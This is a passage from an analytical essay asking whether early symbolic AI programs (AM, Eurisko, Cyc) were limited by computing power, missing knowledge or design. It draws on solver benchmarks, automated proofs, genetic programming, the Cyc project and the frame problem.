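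Letting the old solvers run longer would not have helped much. Raising the time limit from two hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more problems. Koch and colleagues write that a better algorithm typically makes a hard problem solvable first, then algorithms and hardware both make it faster to solve, and once it is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. A faster computer by itself mainly speeds up work on problems that could already be solved.

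In one of their examples, a problem called bell5, the old solver on an old computer explored 687,056 branches in 411 seconds, while the new solver on a new computer needed 915 branches and 0.03 seconds. On another problem, mas76, the number of branches fell only from 467,454 to 192,719, and the total speedup was 57 times, compared with 13,700 times for bell5. The largest gains came from better algorithms that avoided search, and a faster processor alone doesn't reduce the number of branches a program has to explore.

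Linear programming, by contrast, is an old symbolic method that was limited mainly by computer hardware. With few exceptions, the old solvers could handle any problem that the new ones could, given enough time and memory.

Other estimates of the progress in integer programming are much larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a speedup of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015 from better algorithms alone. That would be about 76% a year, against 22% a year between 2001 and 2020 in the study by Koch and colleagues. Besides the difference in periods, the method of counting can change the result. Koch and colleagues show that their own data would give a speedup of 37 with a one-hour time limit for unsolved problems, or 335 with a 24-hour limit. Commercial interests can also affect such numbers. For linear programming, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020)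 notes that one well-known estimate came from a benchmark designed and analyzed by the chief executive of a solver company. The study by Koch and colleagues also had an author employed by Fair Isaac, which sells one of the solvers compared.

In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, which suit dense calculations better than the sparse ones that solvers mostly do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now use them increasingly well for linear programs, and puts the combined speedup of integer programming since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million times. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* also lists graphics processors and AI algorithms among the recent advances. But Koch and colleagues had noticed that each new algorithmic idea was helping a smaller share of problems, so this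 field may also be approaching a plateau.

### Proving theorems

In 1996 a program called EQP, running at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture by the mathematician Herbert Robbins that had defeated people for sixty years. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Robbins had asked whether all of it follows from three equations. Two of them state that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" do not matter. Writing "or" as + and "not" as *n*, the third is:

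*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

A program like EQP searches for a proof by substituting equals for equals to derive new equations until it reaches the one it needs. Faster machines can generate and simplify more equations. Moravec reports that EQP's search took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. That is about 150 trillion instructions, some 30 times as many as Eurisko used for all its fleet design, and would have taken a one-MIPS machine almost five years. Moravec attributes the proof to the faster computers that AI researchers finally got in the 1990s, but he does not compare EQP with an older prover on the same machine, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from hardware.

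The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem took far more computing. The problem is whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible up to 7,825.

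They expressed the question as a SAT problem, with a variable for the colour of each number and two clauses for each triple. Simplifying the formula left 3,745 variables, or about 10¹¹²⁷ possible colourings. One solver then split the problem into a million parts. It tentatively set variables, measured how much each one simplified the rest of the formula, and split on those that simplified it most. It split each part again, and a clause-learning solver solved the resulting pieces.

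The million parts were independent, so adding processors reduced the running time almost in proportion. The calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores and used 35,000 hours of processor time. If each core ran ten billion instructions a second, a one-MIPS machine would have needed about 40,000 years, so the same method could not practically have produced this proof on Lenat's computers.

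Human design reduced the computing needed here as well. Heule and colleagues estimated that the solution would take 300,000 hours in total with the standard rule for choosing where to split. Marijn Heule then adjusted the rule's numerical constants by hand, which cut the total to 35,000. The computation would have been feasible without this change, since 300,000 hours on 800 cores is only about 16 days. Combining the two kinds of solver also helped, by varying amounts. On five parts picked at random, the combined method took between 108 and 228 seconds, while clause learning alone took between 150 and 1,373.

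The finished proof occupied almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took another 16,000 hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a separate check with a program whose own correctness had been formally proved. The final stage of that check alone took 2,608 days of processor time. We can therefore be very confident of the answer, but Heule and colleagues call proofs of this kind, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". The triples proof is a far greater mathematical achievement than anything by AM, which proved nothing. But AM produced concepts, such as prime numbers, that it could use in its later work, while the triples proof left the solver no better equipped for its next problem.

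### Genetic programming

Genetic programming is the closest of these methods to AM and Eurisko, because it searches for programs. It starts with a population of random programs, runs each one, and scores how well it performs the task. It then makes the next generation by copying the better programs, changing them at random, and swapping parts between them. More computing allows larger populations and more generations.

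John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, compared his group's results over about fifteen years, during which its computing power grew by a factor of 130,660, or about five orders of magnitude. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) reports that roughly each tenfold increase came with a more substantial kind of result. The group began with toy problems, then produced results that could compete with human work, then reproduced inventions patented in the twentieth century, and later ones from the twenty-first. Finally, a run of nearly 29 days on a 1,000-node machine produced two new inventions in automatic control, which earned a patent.

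This is good evidence that a search through programs can keep benefiting from more computing, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from hardware. Koza ranked the results himself, and his group also chose new tasks and changed its techniques during those years. Many of its later successes relied on a developmental process, in which the evolved program builds a circuit step by step from a simple starting point, and on representing designs in the terms engineers normally use. Nobody ran the earliest version on the last machine, the comparison that was so revealing for SAT solvers.

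The amount of computing still matters for Eurisko. Koza's group used about 10¹⁷ processor cycles in a typical run to reproduce recently patented circuits. If one cycle counts as one instruction, that is roughly 20,000 times the total for Eurisko's fleet designs. People who think Eurisko's runs were too short can fairly argue that a cruder way of changing programs, with no heuristics that learn, produced patentable inventions when it had far more computing than Lenat did.

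### What let these methods use more computing

All these methods apply the same operations to whatever they generate. A chess move leads to another chess position, and a learned clause is still a clause, so the program can keep applying those operations however many items it has generated. AM's definitions all had the same form, but edits to the long ones usually produced nonsense, and CANONIZE could not work on its own results. Eurisko's slots partly fixed this.

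Uniformity cannot be the whole explanation, because random changes usually damage programs in genetic programming too. A damaged program does little harm there because it scores poorly and leaves few or no descendants. This works only because the computer can score every candidate without human review, and the other methods have a similar advantage. The rules of chess determine who has won. A solver can check a proposed SAT solution very quickly, and a separate program can check a proof that no solution exists. In integer programming, the bound shows how far the best solution so far could be from the optimum. Much of the guidance during the search is crude, such as a chess evaluation or a rule for splitting a formula, but the final test does not depend on it. Genetic programming often relies on simulators, which are less exact, and Koza includes good simulators and a clear objective among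 the conditions that favour it.

AM had nothing comparable. It rated its concepts by its own measures of interest, and a person decided whether they were any good. Eurisko had a usable test in two areas, since a simulated battle has a winner and a simulated circuit either works or does not. Its most convincing successes were in those areas. It judged its own heuristics mainly by Worth scores, which a rule like H59 could inflate. With a million times more computing, Eurisko could have tried many more heuristics, but it would also have had many more chances to reward useless ones.

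Eurisko could in principle have tested a fleet-design heuristic better by designing fleets with and without it and comparing how often they won. If this took 100 battles each way, at 2 to 30 minutes a battle, one comparison would have taken between about seven hours and four days on a Dolphin. All 1,300 hours would then have covered between 13 and 195 heuristics. A processor 10,000 times faster could make each comparison in under a minute. The unreliable scores were a design fault, but scarce computing made them hard to replace.

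The successful methods also work toward a goal that people set in advance, so they can discard anything that does not contribute to it. Eurisko had such a goal when it designed fleets. AM's only goal was to find more concepts, so it had no firm basis for rejecting any of them. Lenat could not simply have added a final goal to a process meant to be open-ended, but he could have fixed a measure of progress, such as battles won per hour of design time.

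None of the programs described here redesigned its own method. A clause-learning solver adds clauses, but it derives them by a procedure that never changes. People invented clause learning and cutting planes, wrote Deep Blue's evaluation terms, and adjusted the constants for the triples proof. The closest to an exception is Alex Fukunaga's work, cited by Koza, on automatically discovering search heuristics for SAT solvers. He published it in 2002 and 2004, using genetic programming in the later paper. One program improved another's method, but the genetic programming system itself did not change, and a better SAT solver did not make that system better at finding new heuristics.

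## Was knowledge the scarce ingredient?

By the mid-1980s Lenat had come to think that his discovery programs stalled because they contained too little knowledge about the world, and that people would have to enter an enormous amount of it by hand before any program could learn well on its own. On this view the programs were still short of something, but it was data rather than processor time. A program can lack either one while having plenty of the other.

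### Brittleness and the bottleneck

Lenat's new view owed much to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. McCarthy described one of its failures in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend a course of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient could die of dehydration first. MYCIN had no way to represent events that follow one another in time, so its recommendation could not account for what would happen to the patient before the drug worked. Researchers use the term brittleness for this tendency to perform well on cases the rules cover and fail abruptly on others.

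Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, illustrate the cause with a simple medical rule. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have *x*?" and the patient answers yes, the program concludes that the patient has *x*. This works unless *x* is something people lie about, such as a family history of insanity. The builders can add an exception, but they will have to keep adding more as they find other things people lie about. The rule looks sensible to us because we know what doctors, patients and interviews are, but to the program these are arbitrary labels, and the rule might as well read "if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, then conclude F002(B, C)".

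More rules would help, but they were slow to obtain. Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work on expert systems. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) describes the usual procedure, in which a "knowledge engineer" interviews an expert and translates the answers into a form the program can use. Experts find it hard to say what they know, and they think in different terms from the engineer. Making it easier for experts to talk to the program would only partly help, because their most valuable knowledge is their rules of thumb, which they rarely think about explicitly and almost never publish.

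In 1980, Lenat preferred to remove both the expert and the engineer and let the program discover knowledge for itself. Eurisko was supposed to show that this could work. Five years later he had changed his mind and thought people had to enter knowledge by hand first, because discovery did not work without it.

### The argument from Dendral

The fullest statement of the new position is by Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Their best evidence came from Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped to build that works out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, they list how many candidate structures remained as the program received each further source of information:

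| Information added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

They remark that a computer with 43 million processors, which might be built by 1995, could speed up a blind search by the same factor. Researchers could already get that speedup in 1965 by talking to chemists.

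The comparison favours knowledge even more than they claim, because a computer 43 million times faster would have listed all the candidates sooner without showing which was right. But most of the reduction came from the last line of the table, nuclear magnetic resonance, which cut the candidates by a factor of a million. The three lines before it cut them by a factor of 40 in total. Nuclear magnetic resonance is a measurement made on the substance itself, so the program gained new evidence about this molecule as well as rules for interpreting it. Some of the reduction that the table credits to knowledge therefore came from ordinary data.

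From cases like this, Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it has. They accepted that faster hardware could be enough when the goal is a fixed level of performance, such as beating all humans at chess. For other tasks, they expected it to speed up an exponentially growing search by only a constant factor, whereas knowledge might reduce the exponent. They also hypothesised that intelligent behaviour does not require a sophisticated control structure that had yet to be invented. In their view, strategies for reasoning are just more knowledge, which a standard program can apply.

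*Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes a similar "Knowledge strategy", in which the problem of intelligence is epistemological and progress comes from better ways to express, recognise and use particular forms of knowledge rather than from computational power. This strategy leaves much more room for new designs than Lenat and Feigenbaum's hypothesis does, because a better way to express knowledge is itself a design.

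### Why discovery needed a head start

Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that AM and Eurisko probably had adequate methods but started with far too little knowledge. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a major blaze. A program learns new things by relating them to what it already knows, so one that knows little learns slowly and has trouble telling which of its generalisations will be useful.

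They drew a graph of how fast a program could acquire knowledge by each of three methods, depending on how much it already knew. Hand entry goes at a roughly constant rate however much the program knows. Learning from language, by reading and conversation, barely works at first but overtakes hand entry once the program knows enough to understand what it reads. Discovery also speeds up as knowledge grows, and it becomes the only method left when the program reaches the limits of human knowledge. They put every program written by then, including their own, at the far left of the graph, where the curve for learning is almost flat.

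This gave them a research programme for three decades. The plan was to build a broad knowledge base by hand, then have the program take over most of the work by reading, and finally have it do research of its own. They thought the first two stages might take about ten years each and give the program the breadth and depth of human knowledge, but they ranked this forecast as the least certain of their main claims.

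The curves do not fit AM very well. If discovery gets faster as a program learns more, AM should have done at least as well with 300 concepts as with 115, but its hit rate fell sharply. Lenat and Feigenbaum could reply that a few hundred mathematical concepts are very few compared with what a person knows, so AM never left the flat part of the curve, but that would explain slow progress rather than a decline. Lenat's earlier explanation, that AM's definitions had grown longer, still accounts for the decline better.

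Lenat's geometry experiment somewhat supports the knowledge explanation, since a little new knowledge made AM productive again. But the experiment does not show that adding enough knowledge would have kept AM productive. Nobody gave AM or Eurisko a knowledge base a thousand times larger, and Lenat and Feigenbaum reported no smaller test in which a program learned faster because it had started with more knowledge.

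### How Cyc was to reach the threshold

Lenat began Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In 1985, he and his colleagues set out a plan to enter the contents of a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, along with the knowledge readers already needed to understand them. This background knowledge mattered more because the encyclopedia left it out. It gave the date of Napoleon's death, for example, but didn't mention that he could not be in two places at once.

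They would begin with about 400 articles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. For each one they encoded the stated facts, moved each fact up to the most general concept for which it held, and wrote down the unstated facts a reader would need. The first article they tried was three sentences about coke, the fuel used to extract metal from ore. It left unstated that industrial processes generally turn cheaper things into more valuable ones, since otherwise nobody would run them. Another example reads "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To infer that Wellington must have heard the news, a program needs the facts that people react only to events they are aware of, that news of famous people spreads, and that an old enemy would take an interest.

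Even a trivial sentence could take some thought to encode. "Grebes have small wings" might mean small compared with a metre stick, the rest of the bird, or the wings of other water birds. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings and gave Cyc a separate kind of slot for each. The intended meaning was that the ratio of wing size to body size is lower in grebes than in a typical water bird.

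The doctor's interview shows what they hoped to gain from this work. The person entering the rule would have to specify that asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which Cyc already classified as a kind of communicating. Cyc's record for communicating listed conditions for success, including that the listener must be able to understand the speaker and the speaker must want to get the message across. Its record for remembering, a step in answering any question, included the condition that the memory be accurate. Cyc would collect the conditions for every step and negate them to produce a list of exceptions to the rule, including that the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or did not want to tell the truth. The program could then allow for lying without anyone having to list the topics people lie about. This would have been a real improvement on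 MYCIN, although the example uses only a few records that the method's designers had picked to explain it.

After the first 400 articles, 10 to 50 lightly trained people were to add the other 99 percent between 1988 and 1993, by copying the record for a similar article and changing what was different. Lenat and colleagues estimated that this would take about 150 person-years, with each person completing one paragraph a day. Two years later, the estimate was 200 person-years and $50 million for just under a million records. Lenat and Feigenbaum arrived at the figure of about a million in three ways. The encyclopedia had 30,000 articles, at about 30 records each. A Japanese dictionary project planned to cover 200,000 words in each of a few languages. And the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had guessed that people store four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, which comes to about 800,000.

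The 1985 plan depended on later articles needing few new common-sense records. In the autumn of that year, each new article still required dozens, but Lenat and colleagues expected this to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. At that rate, the last 25,000 articles would need 2,500 new records, compared with 600,000 at two dozen per article. The team planned to measure whether the rate fell, and said that if it didn't, they would have to find a new way to organise common-sense knowledge.

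### Smith's objection

Brian Cantwell Smith, the designer of 3-Lisp, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He objected that they went straight from broad claims about the power of knowledge to the details of building a database, without the theory that should come between them. They had not explained what makes a structure in a computer mean something, or how that meaning depends on context and use. Smith held that a system's understanding depends on how it takes part in the world around it, and that a store of explicit statements cannot provide that by itself.

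If he was right, the shortage of knowledge was a design fault, since more statements of the same kind would not add what was missing. Lenat could answer that a program can be useful without settling what meaning is. The interview example partly supports Lenat, because finding the exceptions requires only the right records and a rule for combining them.

The Cyc team soon ran into a narrower version of Smith's problem. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues assumed that AI researchers had understood enough about representation for many years and that no one had sat down to do the job. By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum listed time, space and belief among the things researchers did not yet know how to represent well, and reported that the team was putting a large, unplanned effort into them because the articles kept requiring it. Lenat (1995) recalls also having to work out how to represent causality, intention,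 contradiction and emotion, and how to reason about them efficiently. These are design problems, and entering facts faster would not have solved them. MYCIN had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Adding a missing fact about cholera is easy, but a program with no notion of time may need a new vocabulary before anyone can encode the fact that patients get worse.

### What became of Cyc

According to Lenat, the plan was for language understanding and machine learning to start taking over in the mid-1990s. He and Mary Shepherd had begun the work thinking it would probably fail, but they saw no other way forward.

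The takeover did not happen on schedule, and by the developers' account it still had not happened a quarter of a century later. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), published by Cycorp, the company that develops and sells Cyc, describes a large team that had spent 35 years "painstakingly identifying and formally axiomatizing" tens of millions of rules. If the program had been acquiring most of its knowledge by reading, Cycorp would surely have mentioned it here, since it would have helped sell the product.

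Cyc's tens of millions of rules can't be compared directly with the million records of the original plan, because each record contained many slots. A million records with 30 filled slots each would hold 30 million separate statements. Cycorp reported the number of rules itself and does not define a rule, but the number suggests that Cyc reached roughly the size at which Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected learning to take over. They had thought that even 20 to 50 percent of common knowledge might be enough.

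Cyc also had a computing problem, because a general procedure for logical deduction becomes very slow when it has millions of statements to combine. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues planned to deal with slowness by adding knowledge to guide the reasoning, and to use parallel computers only if that failed. The original system also stored efficient procedures for many common kinds of reasoning, so it would not have to work them out each time. Cyc's developers later took this much further, building specialised reasoners that each handle one kind of inference quickly and using the general procedure only for the rest. People designed these faster methods, as they did Soar's matcher.

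Cycorp defends the result on other grounds. It argues that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs a large volume of training data and cannot explain its answers, and that Cyc avoids all three problems. The point about explanation is the most persuasive, because a chain of readable rules shows how the program reached an answer. But these are advantages of hand-written knowledge as a finished product, whereas the 1987 claim was that programs would use such knowledge to learn.

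### Missing text, or no way to read it?

If the old systems stalled for lack of knowledge, there are two possible reasons they could not get it. One is that little digital text existed, and entering knowledge by hand was slow. The other is that the systems could not have learned from text even with plenty of it.

Lenat and colleagues clearly took the second side. They wrote that having an encyclopedia online would be of little use, because there was "practically nothing that current AI technology could draw from the raw text", so they proposed to re-enter it by hand. They reached this judgement even though they wanted a quick source of knowledge, which would have saved them 150 person-years. The judgement also applies to Eurisko, which could read only units in its own format.

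Cyc's later history supports the same conclusion. Digital text was scarce when the project began, but by 2021 anyone with an internet connection had more than they could use. Computers had also become thousands of times faster. If text had been the main thing missing, Cyc should have started to learn rapidly at some point, but it didn't. Cyc is the closest we have to an old design tried under modern conditions, though it is far from a clean test. Its developers changed the program over the years and had a business to run, and Cyc was never meant to rewrite its own control procedures as Eurisko was. A team with different priorities might also have been able to build a program that read better.

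Meanwhile, other researchers found ways for programs to learn from raw text. Sutton recounts that statistical methods were already beating hand-coded knowledge in speech recognition in the 1970s. Around 1990, a group at IBM translated French into English using statistics from Canadian parliamentary proceedings, which are published in both languages. Most of the field moved to these methods over the following decades, and today's language models learn from huge amounts of text that nobody has rewritten as logic. Such a model can easily explain how Wellington came to hear of Napoleon's death.

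This success counts against one of Lenat's reasons for entering common sense by hand, which was that writers leave it out. A large body of text contains traces of common sense even though individual sentences rarely state it. Hardly anyone writes that dead people receive no letters, for example, but in millions of stories the people who open letters are alive. A program can learn this by looking for regularities in the text, though not by looking for stated facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes that would not come true, but for reading, at least, it turned out to be much more reasonable than they thought.

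The data-scarcity explanation is more convincing for these statistical methods. Suppose someone in 1985 had wanted to learn from the desk encyclopedia by counting how often each word follows each other word. The encyclopedia contains some two million words, at about 70 words an article. If each word took a thousand instructions to process, a machine running a million instructions a second would finish in about half an hour, so computing would not have been an obstacle. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs, and the text could contain at most half a percent of them. Many of the missing pairs would be nonsense, but the program could not tell which ones. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have provided about 45 times as much text, going by Lenat and colleagues' figures, which would help a good deal with pairs but very little with longer sequences.

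A lack of text held back one kind of program in the 1980s, but not the kind that Lenat and his colleagues had built. AM, Eurisko and Cyc did lack knowledge, largely because of their design. They accepted only records made by hand, and there were too few people to make them. This evidence shows that the symbolic programs people built could not read, and that their builders knew this, but it does not prove that every symbolic program would have been unable to read.

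Even if Eurisko had been able to read, it might still have lacked what it needed most. In mathematics, it failed to find powerful new heuristics, which Lenat had said experts almost never write down.

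## Is the frame problem a design fault or a computing cost?

The more a program knows, the more it has to keep up to date when something changes. In 1969 McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes found that this was hard to do in logic. They wanted to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. They had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number. The difficulty, which they called the frame problem, is that a logical description of an action must cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

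### Counting what stays the same

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives a simpler example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Someone paints a red object blue in the house, then moves it to the garden. A program with one rule for the effect of painting and another for the effect of moving can prove that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour. The obvious remedy is to add a frame axiom, a statement that a particular action does not change a particular fact.

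With 1,000 changeable facts and 100 actions, there are 100,000 fact-action pairs. If each action changes five facts, 500 of these pairs are effects and the other 99,500 need frame axioms. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at about twice the number of pairs, or about 200,000 here, because he counts one axiom for a true fact staying true and another for a false fact staying false.

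Some of this burden was due to limited computer memory. At 50 bytes each, 100,000 axioms would fill five megabytes, more than twice the memory of a typical Dolphin but a trivial amount today. Getting the axioms right is harder. A program could generate them from a list of effects, but they would be right only if the list were complete. Anyone willing to assume that it is complete might hope to state that assumption once, as a general rule that nothing changes without a reason.

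### The Yale shooting problem

Ordinary logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a program has concluded that moving an object does not change its colour, it cannot withdraw that conclusion when given the new premise that the object was moved into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions. In McCarthy's version, a fact stays true after an event unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that event. The program considers only interpretations in which no abnormality could be removed without contradicting the premises.

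Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a short story that became known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Being shot with a loaded gun is fatal, and no rule gives waiting any effect. We would expect the person to die, but two interpretations pass the test:

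- The gun stays loaded and the person dies. The only abnormality is that the person does not stay alive through the shooting.
- The gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. The only abnormality is that the gun does not stay loaded through the wait.

We can't remove any abnormality from either interpretation while keeping the rest, so the program can conclude only that the person ends up either alive or dead. A faster computer would reach the same useless conclusion sooner. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in three different nonmonotonic logics.

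Hanks and McDermott traced the failure to the order of reasoning. Reasoning forward from the loading gives the intended story, but if we reason backward and first assume that the person survives, the gun must have become unloaded before it was fired. We prefer interpretations in which abnormal changes happen as late as possible, and the logics could not express this preference. Even the preference is not always right. They note that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

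### Successor state axioms

In 1991 Raymond Reiter of the University of Toronto published a solution that needs no special logic. Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, he wrote one axiom for each changeable fact, covering everything that can affect it. A fact holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. In symbols, for a fact *F*, an action *a* and a situation *s*:

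*F*(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

Here do(*a*, *s*) is the situation after the action, γ⁺ gives the conditions under which the action makes *F* true, and γ⁻ gives those under which it makes *F* false. Reiter called this a successor state axiom.

The shooting story needs only two such axioms. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded before. The person is alive after an action if they were alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. The first axiom rules out the mysterious unloading, so once the gun is loaded it stays loaded through the wait, and the shot kills the person.

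For 1,000 facts and 100 actions, Reiter's method uses 1,100 axioms in place of as many as 200,000. Of the 1,100, 1,000 are successor state axioms and 100 give the conditions in which each action is possible. The method also needs statements that differently named actions are different. Writing one for each pair takes nearly 5,000 statements, but a program can generate them.

Reiter described his method as working "sometimes". Its most important condition is that the list of causes for each fact is complete. Soutchanski adds that actions must happen one at a time and have definite outcomes, which rules out tossing a coin, and that the basic version cannot represent how long actions take. People must also work out indirect effects in advance and include them in the axioms, which is difficult when the effects depend on one another in complicated ways.

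The problem of indirect effects also led researchers back to the frame default, a rule Reiter published in 1980 that a fact remains true if nothing the program can derive contradicts it. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz argues that the Yale example made researchers doubt this rule without testing it, because Hanks and McDermott had translated McCarthy's abnormalities into Reiter's logic instead of using Reiter's own rule. Later programs combined the frame default with one-way rules for effects. A program can use such a rule to infer death from a shot with a loaded gun, but not to infer from survival that the gun was empty, so it does not derive the unwanted story in which the gun is empty and the victim survives.

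By 2001 a program for the Space Shuttle used the frame default to check whether the craft could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system failed. The programmers wrote that flipping a switch changes its position, and the program worked out the other consequences from its description of the equipment.

The history of the frame default slightly supports the view that computing was too scarce. Lifschitz recalls that in 1987 researchers had no software for studying what the rule implied, and the later software borrowed techniques from SAT solvers. But he points out that Prolog, a programming language already in use in 1980, could have run simple cases, though nobody had noticed the connection. On the whole, better formalism solved the narrow logical problem, at least where people can list the causes of change.

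However, this problem can't have stopped AM and Eurisko. They stored facts in slots, and when a program changes one slot, the others keep their old values. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. It takes almost no computation, but it doesn't identify which old values are now wrong.

### Finding what is relevant

The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus saw a larger problem here. Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly true as it acts. Shanahan gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. The robot must update its record of where the cup is, and if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the colour of the teapot has not changed. The robot needs a way to find the beliefs it should reconsider without going through all of them.

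Checking each of the robot's beliefs once is a computing cost. If the robot has ten million beliefs and spends a thousand instructions on each, a one-MIPS machine needs almost three hours and a modern core needs one second. But a belief may matter only in combination with others. Ten million beliefs form about 50 trillion pairs, which would take the modern core two months to check, and checking every group of three would take it more than 500,000 years.

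More speed also doesn't give the robot a standard of relevance. If its job is to make tea, moving the cup matters because the robot can now fill it, whereas if its job is to clean the cupboard, the move matters because it exposes a patch of shelf. Programmers could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context. Dreyfus argued that it can do so only by picking out the relevant features, which depend on a still broader context. Fodor, who called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", added that no one can set the limits of what is relevant in advance, because anything a person knows might turn out to bear on a question.

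Fodor asks how a program would work out what to search for in its own knowledge, and fast search doesn't answer that. A search engine finds every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, and Shanahan accepts that clever indexing can let a program draw on everything it knows without reading it all. But the person who typed the query had already decided that bananas and mandolins were what mattered.

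McDermott replied more modestly that people often miss consequences they could have worked out, as any beginner at chess does, so a program need not find everything relevant to be as good as a person. Russell and Wefald's method for deciding when to stop computing likewise accepts an incomplete search. Fodor objected that McDermott's reply accepts a limit on the search without explaining where to put it. I think the reply is still enough for engineering, where a limit can be useful before anyone can explain why it works. It is not enough for a theory of human thought, which was Fodor's main interest. Lormand (1998) goes further in *Frame Problem*, calling the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem.

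Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a different design, which they thought the brain might use. Many specialist processes run in parallel, with no central procedure deciding what is relevant. Each process responds when it has something to contribute, and the contributions come together in a workspace that all the processes share. This design would not need a master list of relevance rules, but it would take a lot of parallel computing, and each process would still need a good way to determine when to respond.

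### Eurisko's half-frame problem

A self-modifying program also has to update its beliefs about its own rules. For example, a task's rating on Eurisko's agenda could be out of date by the time the program chose its next task. Re-rating the whole agenda before each choice would have been slow.

Lenat noticed that the ratings were usually wrong in only one direction. When Eurisko was choosing a task, the reasons for doing the waiting tasks had often become stale, but new reasons had rarely appeared. He called this the "half-frame problem" because it resembled McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem in a world where changes only go one way.

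Suppose the top three tasks have ratings of 900, 850 and 800, with 500 others below them. Eurisko re-rates the first. If its rating falls to 700, Eurisko puts it back in the agenda and re-rates the second. If that one falls to 820, it is still ahead of the task rated 800, so Eurisko starts work on it. Eurisko has re-rated two of the 503 tasks, and it can skip the rest because their old ratings are upper limits on their new ones, much as an integer-programming solver skips a branch whose bound is too low.

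Eurisko handled some other changes by following links that people had set up. When it recorded that one unit was an example of another, it automatically updated the matching slot in the other unit. A rule that needed a value could also specify whether the value had to be up to date and how much time to spend getting it. These are sensible ways to save computing when the programmer can foresee the consequences of a change.

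Self-improvement often changes the value of other work in ways that are harder to foresee. After Eurisko learned not to replace AND with OR in the conditions of heuristics, any waiting task that depended on such a replacement was worth less. The half-frame device suits this case because the task's value fell. But after Eurisko gained a slot such as IfSimulating, which made heuristics shorter and easier to edit, attempts to improve many of those heuristics were worth more. A task rated 300 might now deserve 950, and Eurisko would not reconsider it until no higher-rated tasks remained, unless a heuristic proposed it again. The assumption that ratings only fall is least safe just after a successful change. Lenat wrote that ratings "almost never" rose but gave no counts, so we can't tell how many good tasks Eurisko overlooked.

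A modern computer could re-rate every task, but that might not help. If no rule had added the new slot to a task's reasons, re-rating the task would produce the same rating as before.

A program with a reliable test can try things out instead of judging which are relevant. Retesting 100 fleet-design heuristics after a single change to the program, with 100 battles using each heuristic and 100 without it, would have taken a Dolphin between four weeks and fourteen months. A machine 10,000 times faster would take between four minutes and an hour. More computing can make up for poor judgement here, but only to a point. Testing all 4,950 pairs of heuristics on the faster machine would take between three hours and two days, and no machine could test all 10³⁰ combinations.

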